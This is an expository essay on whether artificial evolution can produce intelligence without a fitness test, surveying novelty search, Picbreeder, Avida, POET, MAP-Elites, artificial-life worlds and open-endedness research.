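A perfect measure of intelligence, one that could not be fooled, would rank any two finished minds correctly. But for most of an evolutionary search, there are only thousands of very poor candidates to rank. The ones worth keeping are those whose distant descendants will be intelligent, and these may not be the ones that are slightly more intelligent now.

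The search can fail because the test gives all the early candidates the same score. A six-digit combination lock is a perfect test of whether someone knows the combination, but it stays shut whether a guess has five correct digits or none. The fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. Selection has no differences to act on, so the population drifts until some candidate reaches the spike by chance.

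The search can also fail because of deception, when the steps towards the goal score worse than no change at all. Suppose an agent scores 10 and would score 20 if it had a working memory. The memory takes two mutations, one to record what the agent has seen and one to consult the record. Either mutation alone wastes time and lowers the score to 9. If each occurs in one child in 1,000, both occur together in only one child in a million. An agent that already had one of the mutations would need only the other, but selection keeps removing such agents. Their low scores are accurate, because an agent with only one of the mutations is slightly worse than an agent with neither.

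In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and to escape, the wearer must first push them together. As a rule of thumb, Lehman and Stanley expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious.

### How learning puts a slope on a flat landscape

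Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the worst kind of flat landscape. Their organisms had a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent, which allows 2^20 (1,048,576) patterns. One pattern was useful, and all the others were equally useless.

Each organism had 20 genes, one per connection. A gene could be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ?, which left a switch for the organism to set during its lifetime. The organism set all its switches at random, over and over, and stopped if it ever hit the good pattern. Every generation had 1,000 organisms with 1,000 tries each. The algorithm chose parents in proportion to 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of tries an organism had left when it succeeded. For organisms whose other genes are all correct, this formula gives the following averages:

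| Genes left to learning | Patterns to try | Average weight as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Each correct gene halves the number of patterns to try, so the spike now has a slope around it. A single wrong gene still puts the good pattern out of reach and leaves the weight at 1. At the start, when half the genes were ? and the rest were split evenly between 1 and 0, only about three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong gene. Those three had about 13 switches each, too many for most of them to succeed. Once one did succeed, it had several times as many offspring as the others, and its correct genes began to spread.

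The same search without learning never solved the problem. A population of 1,000 random patterns should contain the good one about once in a thousand generations. Even then, mating with almost any other organism would break up the pattern in the children.

The organisms did not pass on what they had learned, so a child inherited the question marks and had to find the settings again. Learning still steered selection towards the correct genes, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. As *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains, learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. In a typical run, the wrong genes disappeared, but the share of question marks fell only from 50 to about 45 per cent. Selection does little to replace the last few, because an organism with two of them does almost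 as well as one with none. Other question marks probably spread because the first successful organisms, whose descendants took over the population, carried them alongside the correct genes.

Hinton and Nowlan argue that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as a whole new organism, and that it takes an animal far less effort than producing one. A computer experiment may not get this advantage. One generation of their simulation can use up to a million tries, which is about as many as blind guessing needs to find the pattern. Learning saves computation only if a try within a lifetime takes much less of it than building and scoring a new candidate, or if the learning method is better than guessing.

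The organisms also had to recognise the good pattern when they found it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning can't guide anything until they have this ability. The ability is easy to assume for a network with one right answer, but an agent trying to become more intelligent would need its own way to tell whether it had succeeded.

### Rewarding simpler skills first

Another remedy is to reward simpler skills that lead to the difficult one. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, measured how much this helps. They used digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Ofria's experiment on copying rates. Each population of 3,600 organisms began as identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Mutations came from copying errors.

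An organism earned extra computing time, and so copied itself faster, if it read in strings of 32 binary digits and output the correct result of any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled its computing time, and the reward rose with difficulty to a factor of 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

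| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes than those in the first row, an average of about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Because simpler functions earned no reward, selection could not favor them as steps toward EQU. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 programs of 50 instructions, so millions of blind tries make no real difference to the chance of finding one that performs EQU.

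No single intermediate step was essential. The researchers removed the reward for each simpler function and each pair of them in turn, and at least one population still evolved EQU every time. This suggests that a series of graded tests can work even if it has gaps.

The researchers also had a complete record of each organism's ancestry. In one population, EQU first appeared at the 111th mutational step from the original program. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, a rewarded function, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. They found the same kind of dependence on a harmful mutation in two other populations. A rule that kept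 only the best scorers would have discarded the organisms carrying these mutations in all three populations, so deception can occur even on a landscape with plenty of intermediate rewards.

Lenski and colleagues chose a function that builds on other rewarded functions, which arguably made success likely. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer for biology, but it doesn't help someone who wants to evolve intelligence. The researchers knew how many NANDs each function needs and could set the rewards to match, whereas nobody has a similar list of the parts of intelligence.

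### Searching for novelty in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tried removing the reward for progress. Their simulated robot had to travel through a maze to a goal within a fixed time. Six sensors measured its distance to the walls and four showed the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved the network that steered it. Reaching the goal is a perfect test of success, but nearly every early robot fails it, so the usual fitness function measures the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time runs out. This measure is deceptive in the harder of their two mazes, because dead ends lead close to the goal while the correct route first leads away from it.

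Novelty search scores a robot by how different its behaviour is from what other robots have done:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's behaviour, which in the maze is the point where it stops. The sum runs over the k behaviours most similar to x, μ₁ to μₖ, from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were very novel when they appeared. The function dist measures the difference between two behaviours, which in the maze is the squared distance between their stopping points.

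With k = 2, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1 and 2 units from its two nearest neighbours, scores (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. A robot that stops in an empty part of the maze, 6 and 8 units from its two nearest neighbours, scores (36 + 64) / 2 = 50, even if it is further from the goal. After several robots have reached that area, stopping there no longer scores well. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search.

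Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, and also tried choosing parents at random.

| Basis of selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average in its successful runs there. It also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. In 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for selection on distance. Early walkers all fall over, and a distance score favours whichever falls furthest. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once those run out, a walker has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

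The results depend on how difference is measured. Lehman and Stanley also tried rewarding unusual scores instead of unusual positions, a method very close to Hutter and Legg's fitness uniform selection. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of the goal can be equally far from it and get the same score, so the method treats them as the same and may lose the one on the right route.

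Novelty search also depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection for closeness did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. A robot could always be novel by leaving the maze at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes.

A large behaviour space is not always a problem. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, which gave the space 400 dimensions, and the results hardly changed. The difficulty seems to come when candidates have endless easy ways to be different. That is worrying for evolving intelligence, because a population of programs could produce new strings of nonsense indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble with pattern classification, where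 no walls or laws of physics limit what a candidate can do.

Novelty search also depends on the experimenter's knowledge. In a maze, a robot's stopping point describes its behaviour well because the goal is a place. An experimenter with a map could remove the deception without novelty search by scoring each robot on its remaining distance along the correct route. For intelligence, there is no such map and no agreed way to compare behaviours. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general, and suggest using it to find rough solutions, then refining them with an ordinary fitness function.

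### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Some of the best-known evidence against explicit goals comes from Picbreeder, a website created by Kenneth Stanley and his students. It showed a visitor 15 images, and clicking on one produced a new set of variations on it. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes how visitors could also publish their images and continue from other people's. A small neural network generated each image by computing the shade of each point from its position, and the NEAT algorithm altered the networks to produce the variations.

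According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, Stanley was using the site in 2007 when an alien turned into a race car. In a later talk, he said he found the car only because he wasn't looking for it. If he had been, he would never have selected the alien, because it does not look like a car. He would not have evolved the alien himself either, so he depended on another visitor who had.

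Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search could find Picbreeder's images by aiming at them. They used Picbreeder's algorithm and kind of network, but scored each candidate by how closely it matched a target image. They raised the population from 15 to 150, allowed up to 30,000 generations, and ran the search 20 times for each of six targets.

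| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections: original | Connections: re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

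Visitors reached the skull after looking at about 1,100 images. None of the 20 targeted runs found it, though each evaluated up to 4.5 million images. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search that scored images by their likeness to a skull would reject them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate comparison of images would make this worse, because it would penalise the doughnut even more heavily. Where targeted runs did succeed, they produced needlessly complicated networks, because the search had patched the image together piece by piece.

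This comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers' search, because the visitors were not trying to make that particular skull. They made thousands of images and published the ones they liked, and the researchers took their targets from those. Reproducing a specific image is much harder than finding one to like, just as dealing a specific hand of cards is much harder than dealing any hand. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection and reply that what needs explaining is Picbreeder's steady supply of recognisable images, including dolphins, penguins and cars.

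That is a reasonable defence of Picbreeder, but it weakens the case against testing for intelligence. Someone who wants to evolve an intelligent machine could accept any of a great many designs, just as many different programs could perform EQU. A goal with many solutions should be easier to reach than a single picture, so the Picbreeder experiment probably exaggerates how badly a test of intelligence would guide a search.

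The search method is also part of the problem. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that gradient descent works well on such targets if someone fixes the network's layout beforehand. But it seems to produce a messier network. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), their web page about the project, compares several networks that draw a skull. In the one that visitors evolved, single weights control features such as the opening of the mouth, while changing a single weight in the one trained by gradient descent can wreck the skull.

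Earle and colleagues also repeated the original Picbreeder, which had no target, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the visitors. In each session, the model chose the images it preferred for 20 generations and then published one. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions. The archives filled with near-copies of the same few forms, such as foxes. On a measure of visual variety, the standard version scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 when every choice was random. The model's images looked more like everyday objects than the random ones did, so its choices had some effect, but they did not make the archive more varied.

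Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the variety score to 0.665, but between 10 and 20 per cent of those archives consisted of dense patterns that people could not interpret. When the model could see ten earlier steps of its session, some runs produced many images of drink-can lids, and in one run all the top-rated images were lids. A model's taste can itself act as a narrow fitness function. Picbreeder's success evidently required judges with varied tastes who could recognise something promising, as well as the absence of a target.

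### Could anyone write the ladder?

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extend the argument from computing to science, education and society. They hold that steadily measuring progress towards an ambitious goal is a poor way to achieve it, because the stepping stones rarely resemble the goal. Applying this to intelligence, Woolley and Stanley point out that neither flight nor human-level intelligence was an objective when evolution began, and ask whether such triumphs "only result because they were not objectives".

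A test of reasoning would have failed early in evolution. The wormlike ancestor that we share with octopuses would have scored zero, like every other animal alive at the time, so a breeder using the test would have had no reason to keep it. Still, evolution's lack of goals is weak evidence that goals do harm, because evolution produced everything without a goal, including things that breeders can easily produce on purpose. Selecting for brain size gave Kotrschal's guppies bigger brains within three generations.

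In 2008 Legg proposed avoiding the problem with tests that start out trivial and get harder as the agents improve. Worms, for example, would face problems that some of them solve slightly better than others, rather than a reasoning test. Lehman and Stanley object that whoever writes such a series must already know the stepping stones to the goal. They think this takes close knowledge of the problem even for modest tasks, and may be impossible for ambitious ones.

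The disagreement is partly about whether there is a series of gradually harder tests that leads to general intelligence. Our ancestors evolved from worms to humans in small steps, but each step only had to leave the animal able to survive and reproduce. Some steps may have made an animal do worse on any reasonable test of intelligence, just as losing NAND set back the organism that was about to gain EQU.

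A measure can rank agents correctly and still fail to guide selection toward the better ones. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives a higher score to an agent that plans two steps ahead than to one that looks up its next action in a table. But selection can get from the table to the planner only if a series of mutations connects them with few large drops in score, and a partly evolved planner may well score worse than a good table. Whether such a series exists depends as much on how the agents are encoded as on the test.

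The sceptics may be asking for too much when they say that, even if the ladder exists, someone must be able to write it before the search has climbed it. A computer can generate tests of rising difficulty without anyone listing the stages, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test does by moving to more complex environments when an agent does well. The order of such tests may not match the order in which abilities build on one another. Lenski's results suggest that a rough ladder might be enough, since leaving out one or two rewards reduced the share of successful populations only from 46 to 34 per cent. But EQU needs only a few dozen instructions, and evolving a mind may not tolerate the same gaps.

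Next-word prediction is probably the best evidence that a test can reward each small step towards intelligence, and nobody had to plan the steps. Gradient descent has progressed through them, but evolutionary searches from scratch have not got far. To find out whether evolution can do better, someone would have to run graded tests and novelty search on the same population, with far more computation than either has had. The alternative is a system that generates its own tasks, so that nobody has to plan them beforehand.

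## Selection without a measure of intelligence

Natural evolution never tested any animal for intelligence, so perhaps an artificial version does not need a test either. *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (Channon, 1996), a master's dissertation at the University of Sussex, describes two ways to build a machine with the kind of intelligence that people or ants have. Designers can understand intelligence well enough to program it, or they can build a system that outperforms their specifications. A fitness function doesn't suit the second way, because whoever writes one has to specify what is good, and "we cannot specify what intelligence is". Channon therefore wanted to remove the fitness function. Agents would live and die in a virtual world, and behaviour that helped them reproduce would spread.

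An experiment from 1987 shows what he had in mind. Sannier and Goodman put simple agents in a world with two farms, whose summers alternated. A farm yielded less if the agents had overeaten there or neglected it the season before. Eating made an agent stronger, and it needed a certain strength to stay alive and a higher one to reproduce. Two ways of life evolved that nobody had specified. Farmers stayed on one farm, while nomads circled the world and reached each farm in its summer. When the experimenters separated the two groups, the farmers managed alone, but the nomads needed farmers to keep the farms productive between visits.

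Channon and Damper later put the argument more strongly in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*: "Artificial selection can only select for that which is specified." In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, they called such selection "fundamentally inadequate" for producing complex behaviour that people could not design themselves.

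Selecting by a score can also produce surprises, because a fitness function specifies the score but not how to raise it. Nobody specified the falling poles that scored well as jumpers, and language models learned to translate when they were trained only to predict text. But a score still has to be connected with intelligence somehow, and removing the score helps only if something else provides that connection.

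### Living and dying in an artificial world

Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, was one of the first of these worlds. It contained short programs that copied themselves within a shared block of memory. When the memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs, and programs that made errors went sooner. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites soon evolved with only 45 instructions and no copying code, so they used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that could resist them evolved next. But Tierra favoured small programs because they copied themselves faster, and one lineage got down to 22 instructions. In Avida, the similar system that Lenski and colleagues used, organisms evolved logic functions because the experimenters rewarded those functions with computing time.

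Larry Yaeger's Polyworld (1994) gave its agents simulated vision and neural networks, and let them eat, mate and fight. The first agents could not sustain a population, so the program bred them with an improvised fitness function until their descendants could. In one version, giving birth used no energy, and a species evolved that mostly sat still, mated and ate its young. An experimenter can evidently leave loopholes in a simulated world's rules as well as in a fitness function.

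Channon's own world was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with up to 400 agents. Each agent's neural network could make it turn, move forward, or try to mate with or kill the agent in front. The first successful agents just spun round, mating or killing all the time. Later ones moved about as they killed. A run usually ended when very good killers wiped out most of the population and then died. The few agents left could turn but not move, so they could not evolve any further.

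A later version, Geb, lasted longer. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while fighting and reproducing. Channon and Damper found that its members mated with a neighbour just before killing it, and the offspring usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way. "Rebels" then evolved that turned to face the dominant species and kept their direction as they attacked. Nobody had set up this small arms race, though neither strategy was very clever.

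Modern hardware allows far bigger worlds. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute ran populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to about a million squares. Each agent has its own neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights. It needs water, energy and biomass, the material for making offspring, and when it has enough, it can produce a child with a slightly mutated copy of its network. There is no crossover, no learning during life and no reward.

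One experiment used a beach with water on one side. Agents that wandered onto land often failed to find their way back and died there. Their bodies left biomass on the beach, and the sea slowly ran out of it. In one typical run without a compass sense, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a matching run with a compass, at around 150,000 steps agents began to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps.

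When agents had a compass, this behaviour evolved in all four runs at every grid size from 256 by 256 upwards. It evolved less reliably in smaller worlds, where populations often died out first. On a 512 by 512 grid, it evolved in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west always leads from the island to water, while no such simple rule works around the lake. In an all-water world where agents could also attack, those that could see nearby squares moved less and ate more, and about three quarters of their attacks killed something.

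These are real adaptations that nobody scored, but they are simple. The networks also have a fixed size and no memory, so no agent could have evolved to remember where it last found food. As John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, Aaron Walsman, who led the study, wants to find out what a world and its agents need before a given behaviour can evolve. He isn't trying to provide a new way to engineer AI soon.

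### Opponents instead of tests

Another way to avoid writing a test is competitive coevolution, in which a second population provides the test. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order, alongside sets of test cases. Networks scored by sorting the test cases correctly, and test cases scored when networks failed to sort them. Once networks could handle the easy cases, harder ones spread. The best network evolved this way needed 61 comparisons to sort 16 numbers, compared with 65 for the best one evolved without evolving tests. The best network known at the time used 60.

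Competition can also save the experimenter from designing an opponent. In 1994, Craig Reynolds evolved controllers for the game of tag by having them chase each other, so he did not need a good player to start with. An evolving opponent is usually about as strong as the agent it faces, so the game is neither too hard nor too easy.

But the scores are relative. If both sides improve equally, each still wins about half its games, and the experimenter can't tell this from no progress at all. Each generation can also beat the one before it without any overall progress, as when a population of rock-paper-scissors players shifts from rock to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock.

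The rules of the game also limit what competition can produce. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, has produced superhuman Go players. But Clune (2019) points out in *AI-GAs* that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search drops the score altogether and rewards only behaviour that differs from what came before. Quality diversity algorithms, a related family, bring the score back but use it only to compare candidates of the same kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user first chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to vary, such as its height and weight. Each feature is split into bands, which gives a grid of cells. Then the algorithm runs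 as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates and measure the performance and features of each.
2. Put each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, and make an altered copy of its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
4. Measure the copy, and find the cell that matches its features.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the copy takes the place. Otherwise discard the copy.
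6. Return to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the only feature is height, with three bands. The best short robot has a speed of 3, the best tall one has a speed of 7, and there is no medium one yet. A mutant of the short robot is of medium height and has a speed of 2. It is slower than both of the others, but it is kept because the medium cell is empty. Later, it produces a tall mutant with a speed of 9, which replaces the previous tall robot. Ordinary selection would probably have discarded the medium robot. Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites often finds a better single candidate than methods that search only for the best one, though they called these results preliminary.

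The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. With ten bands per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, and each cell may need many trials. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) identifies the large number of evaluations as the method's main drawback. It proposes to reduce that number by using the fact that good candidates tend to have similar genotypes, even when they behave very differently.

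MAP-Elites makes the search less likely to get stuck, but it does not solve the problem of how to measure intelligence. Someone still has to choose a performance measure and decide which differences between minds should place them in separate cells.

### Environments that evolve with the agents

The maze, the game board and the farm all stayed as their designers made them. In an experiment by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, mazes evolved alongside the agents that had to solve them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. This is a minimal criterion, which candidates either meet or don't, with no advantage for exceeding it. The mazes became more complex, and the agents evolved to solve them. But selection did not favor agents that got better at a maze they had already solved, and the system discarded any new maze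 that no current agent could solve, even if one of them could soon have learned to solve it.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to fix both problems. POET's agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It starts with one agent on flat ground and repeats four steps:

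1. Every so often, make altered copies of courses whose agents score at least 200, which usually means they reach the end.
2. Keep only new courses on which an agent scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither hopeless nor trivial. Prefer the most unusual, and drop the oldest courses once there are more than 20.
3. Improve each agent on its own course with an evolution strategy.
4. From time to time, try agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

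Wang and colleagues then ran the same evolution strategy from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved. One had wide gaps, one had very rough ground and one had high stumps. The best scores from five runs on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively, and a score of 230 was needed to count as a solution. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

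A gradual curriculum that started on flat ground and increased the obstacles step by step towards the target did better. Given as much computation as POET had used to reach the target, it often solved the easiest of three groups of courses but could not match POET on the two harder ones.

The fourth step was essential for solving the hardest group of courses. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of them. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its offspring, on a course with small stumps, kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. The offspring was then transferred back to the flat course, where it replaced the original agent and reached a score of 349 after further training. The original agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

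The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were courses that POET had happened to reach, just as the targets in the Picbreeder experiment were pictures that visitors had happened to like. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee reaching a goal chosen in advance. Still, the failure of the gradual curriculum is evidence that a single series of increasingly difficult tests is not always enough to reach a goal, even when the goal is known exactly.

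POET describes each course with a short list of numbers, such as gap width and stump height. This limits its variety, because it can widen a gap but can't invent a door or a game of chess. According to the follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original also struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Clune's three pillars

Clune, one of POET's designers, wants to automate the whole process. He contrasts two routes to general AI. On what he calls the manual path, researchers discover the parts of intelligence one by one and eventually have to fit them together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much as possible by itself and has three pillars:

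- It searches for the architecture of the network.
- It searches for the learning algorithm.
- It generates the environments in which agents learn, including the rewards.

NEAT is an early example of work on the first pillar, and AutoML-Zero is an early example for the second. POET was a first step towards the third, which Clune considers the hardest. He does not want people to call the whole scheme evolutionary, because gradient methods could do much of the searching.

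Clune thinks this route is more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he is very uncertain. Researchers spent decades designing visual features by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features performed better. He expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. He also argues that an AI-GA could make good use of ever cheaper computation, and that small teams can start now, whereas assembling dozens of hand-made parts might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. He says it is also the only approach we know can work, because evolution on Earth has already produced general intelligence.

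Evolution's success shows that some process of this kind can work, but not that it can work with the computation people will have. Clune acknowledges this, but bets that researchers can find out what made natural evolution productive and copy only that, which would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

So far, neither path has happened as Clune described it. The leading systems of 2026 are language models. People chose their basic architecture and training method, and the models were first trained mostly on human writing, so the three pillars did not produce them. But nobody had to assemble hundreds of separate parts either. Clune had allowed that only a few building blocks might be needed, and had suggested that an AI-GA might draw its tasks from the internet.

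He considered selecting for intelligence and rejected it as unrealistic, because nobody can measure it well enough and even a good measure would give no guidance for most of the search. Instead, he proposes that the system keep producing more environments and agents that can handle them, and he expects general AI to eventually appear among the agents. He says no definition is needed because "we will know it when we see it."

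Clune does not claim to know which environments the system should generate. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents do, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition rules out puzzles that have nothing in common with the other environments. But an endless series of new card games could meet both conditions and might never produce an agent that can do science. Clune himself asks how to keep the environments relevant to our world.

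### What happened when the score was removed

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested what happens when an evolving population loses its fitness function. The program gradually removed this external score in 12 runs, each with a population of 512 and lasting 10,000 generations. Sharma counted evolution as still active if typically at least a tenth of changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven runs met this criterion, but with so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

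Seven of the twelve runs stayed active. In all seven, evolution continued but the complexity of the agents levelled off.

Sharma then let agents change their surroundings by leaving a long-lasting chemical, much as beavers and earthworms change theirs. Agents in a control group incurred the same penalty but left no chemical. After ten runs of 50,000 generations in each group, the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both, and they did not seem to respond to the chemical at all. A later version also protects new structures by grouping similar agents into species, as NEAT does. The two groups have started to differ, but only in two short trial runs.

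Genesis still chooses between agents, too. Agents must meet fixed resource limits to survive, and the program then compares the survivors on energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions. An agent wins a comparison if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Another part of the program adjusts the harshness of the world to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and an archive brings back old genotypes when variety runs low. Without either of these parts, more than 90 per cent of runs failed. The archive could also raise the measured activity by itself, since it puts old genetic changes back into the population.

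Sharma next plans to evolve the laws of the worlds, with each world reproducing in proportion to the complexity it sustains. This would reintroduce a fitness function, applied to worlds instead of agents.

### Why artificial worlds run out of surprises

Artificial worlds tend to produce a burst of new behaviour and then little more. The simplest explanation is that their agents run out of useful new things to do. In Channon's world, an agent can turn, move, mate and kill, and once a population does these well, a bigger brain helps little. On Earth, organisms create opportunities for other organisms. In Clune's example, gazelles make it possible to live as a cheetah, and cheetahs make it possible to live as a microbe inside one. Tierra's parasites also created opportunities, but only a few, because the programs in that world were very short.

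Agents may also be unable to become more complex even when complexity would help them, like the Harvard agents with no memory. Small worlds are also fragile. A few efficient killers ended Channon's runs, but a larger population can lose many members and recover.

These explanations imply a need for richer agents in bigger, richer worlds, which take far more computation. Bejjani and colleagues' largest runs took only about ten hours on one H100 chip. Even if 60,000 agents had been alive throughout, their networks would have needed less than 10^16 arithmetic operations, which the chip could do in several seconds at full speed. Nearly all the time must have gone to other things, such as simulating the grid and moving data. That grid has no real physics. POET's courses have a little, in two dimensions, and each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores to train walkers with fewer than 3,000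 weights each.

Walsman told John that it is unclear how rich a simulated world would have to be to evolve something like an octopus. It might take a whole world, or a small, well-designed one might be enough.

### What would count as open-ended

It is also hard to tell whether a simulated world is still producing anything new. Geb's activity records suggested that new species kept appearing, but Channon and Damper could not say what the later ones were doing, because their neural networks were too hard to understand.

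*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable for that observer. They are novel if, however much the observer has seen, later products keep getting harder to predict from that history. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given future product easier to predict. A ticking clock isn't novel, because its later ticks are no harder to predict. A series of fair coin tosses is neither novel nor learnable, because every toss is equally unpredictable and past tosses don't help predict it. A player who keeps inventing strategies that a student can follow meets both conditions for as long as the inventions last and the student can keep up.

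The definition turns a vague idea into something researchers can measure once they choose an observer, such as a group of people or a language model. But observers may disagree, and a system may stop being open-ended for one of them only because that observer can no longer learn from it. Any positive result is also provisional, because the definition concerns an endless process and every experiment stops. Sharma's stricter and simpler test is whether the agents' complexity keeps rising, and no Genesis experiment has passed it.

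Open-endedness is not the same as intelligence. Clune notes that an algorithm could keep inventing new music forever without producing a general mind, and that another could produce a general mind and then stop. A system can also meet the 2024 definition without covering everything people care about.

### Where the criterion went

People still decided what selection would favour in all these systems, even when they did not write it down as a score.

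| System | What lets a candidate reproduce or stay | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's grid worlds | Gathering enough resources before dying | Terrain, resources, senses and actions |
| Competing populations | Beating the current opponents | The rules of the game |
| MAP-Elites | Being the best in its cell | The performance measure and the features |
| POET | Walking best on a course that is neither too hard nor too easy | The walking score, the limits and the types of obstacle |
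| Genesis | Staying within resource limits and winning comparisons | The limits and the three measures |

Channon's proposal has an advantage, because a world without a fitness function needs a test of intelligence only at the end, to recognise success. A fitness function has to rank millions of candidates, most of them very poor. The final test can take a lot of time and resources, and it doesn't matter if it gives every early agent zero. Clune's "we will know it when we see it" is much more reasonable as a final check than as a fitness function, although someone would have to notice one promising agent among 60,000.

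Without a measure of intelligence, the experimenter has to build a world in which intelligence helps organisms survive and reproduce. This may be easier than defining intelligence, since people know many situations in which being clever helps. But it is the same problem in another form, and mistakes are harder to see. If the world allows an easier way to survive, selection will favor it, as it did in Tierra, where programs shrank, in Polyworld, where agents ate their young, and on Earth, where most organisms survive without much intelligence.

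Dropping the measure also loses much of the computational saving that Shulman and Bostrom hoped to get by selecting for intelligence alone, because most of the selection will again act on other traits. A well-designed world could recover some of the saving, but nobody has shown how much.

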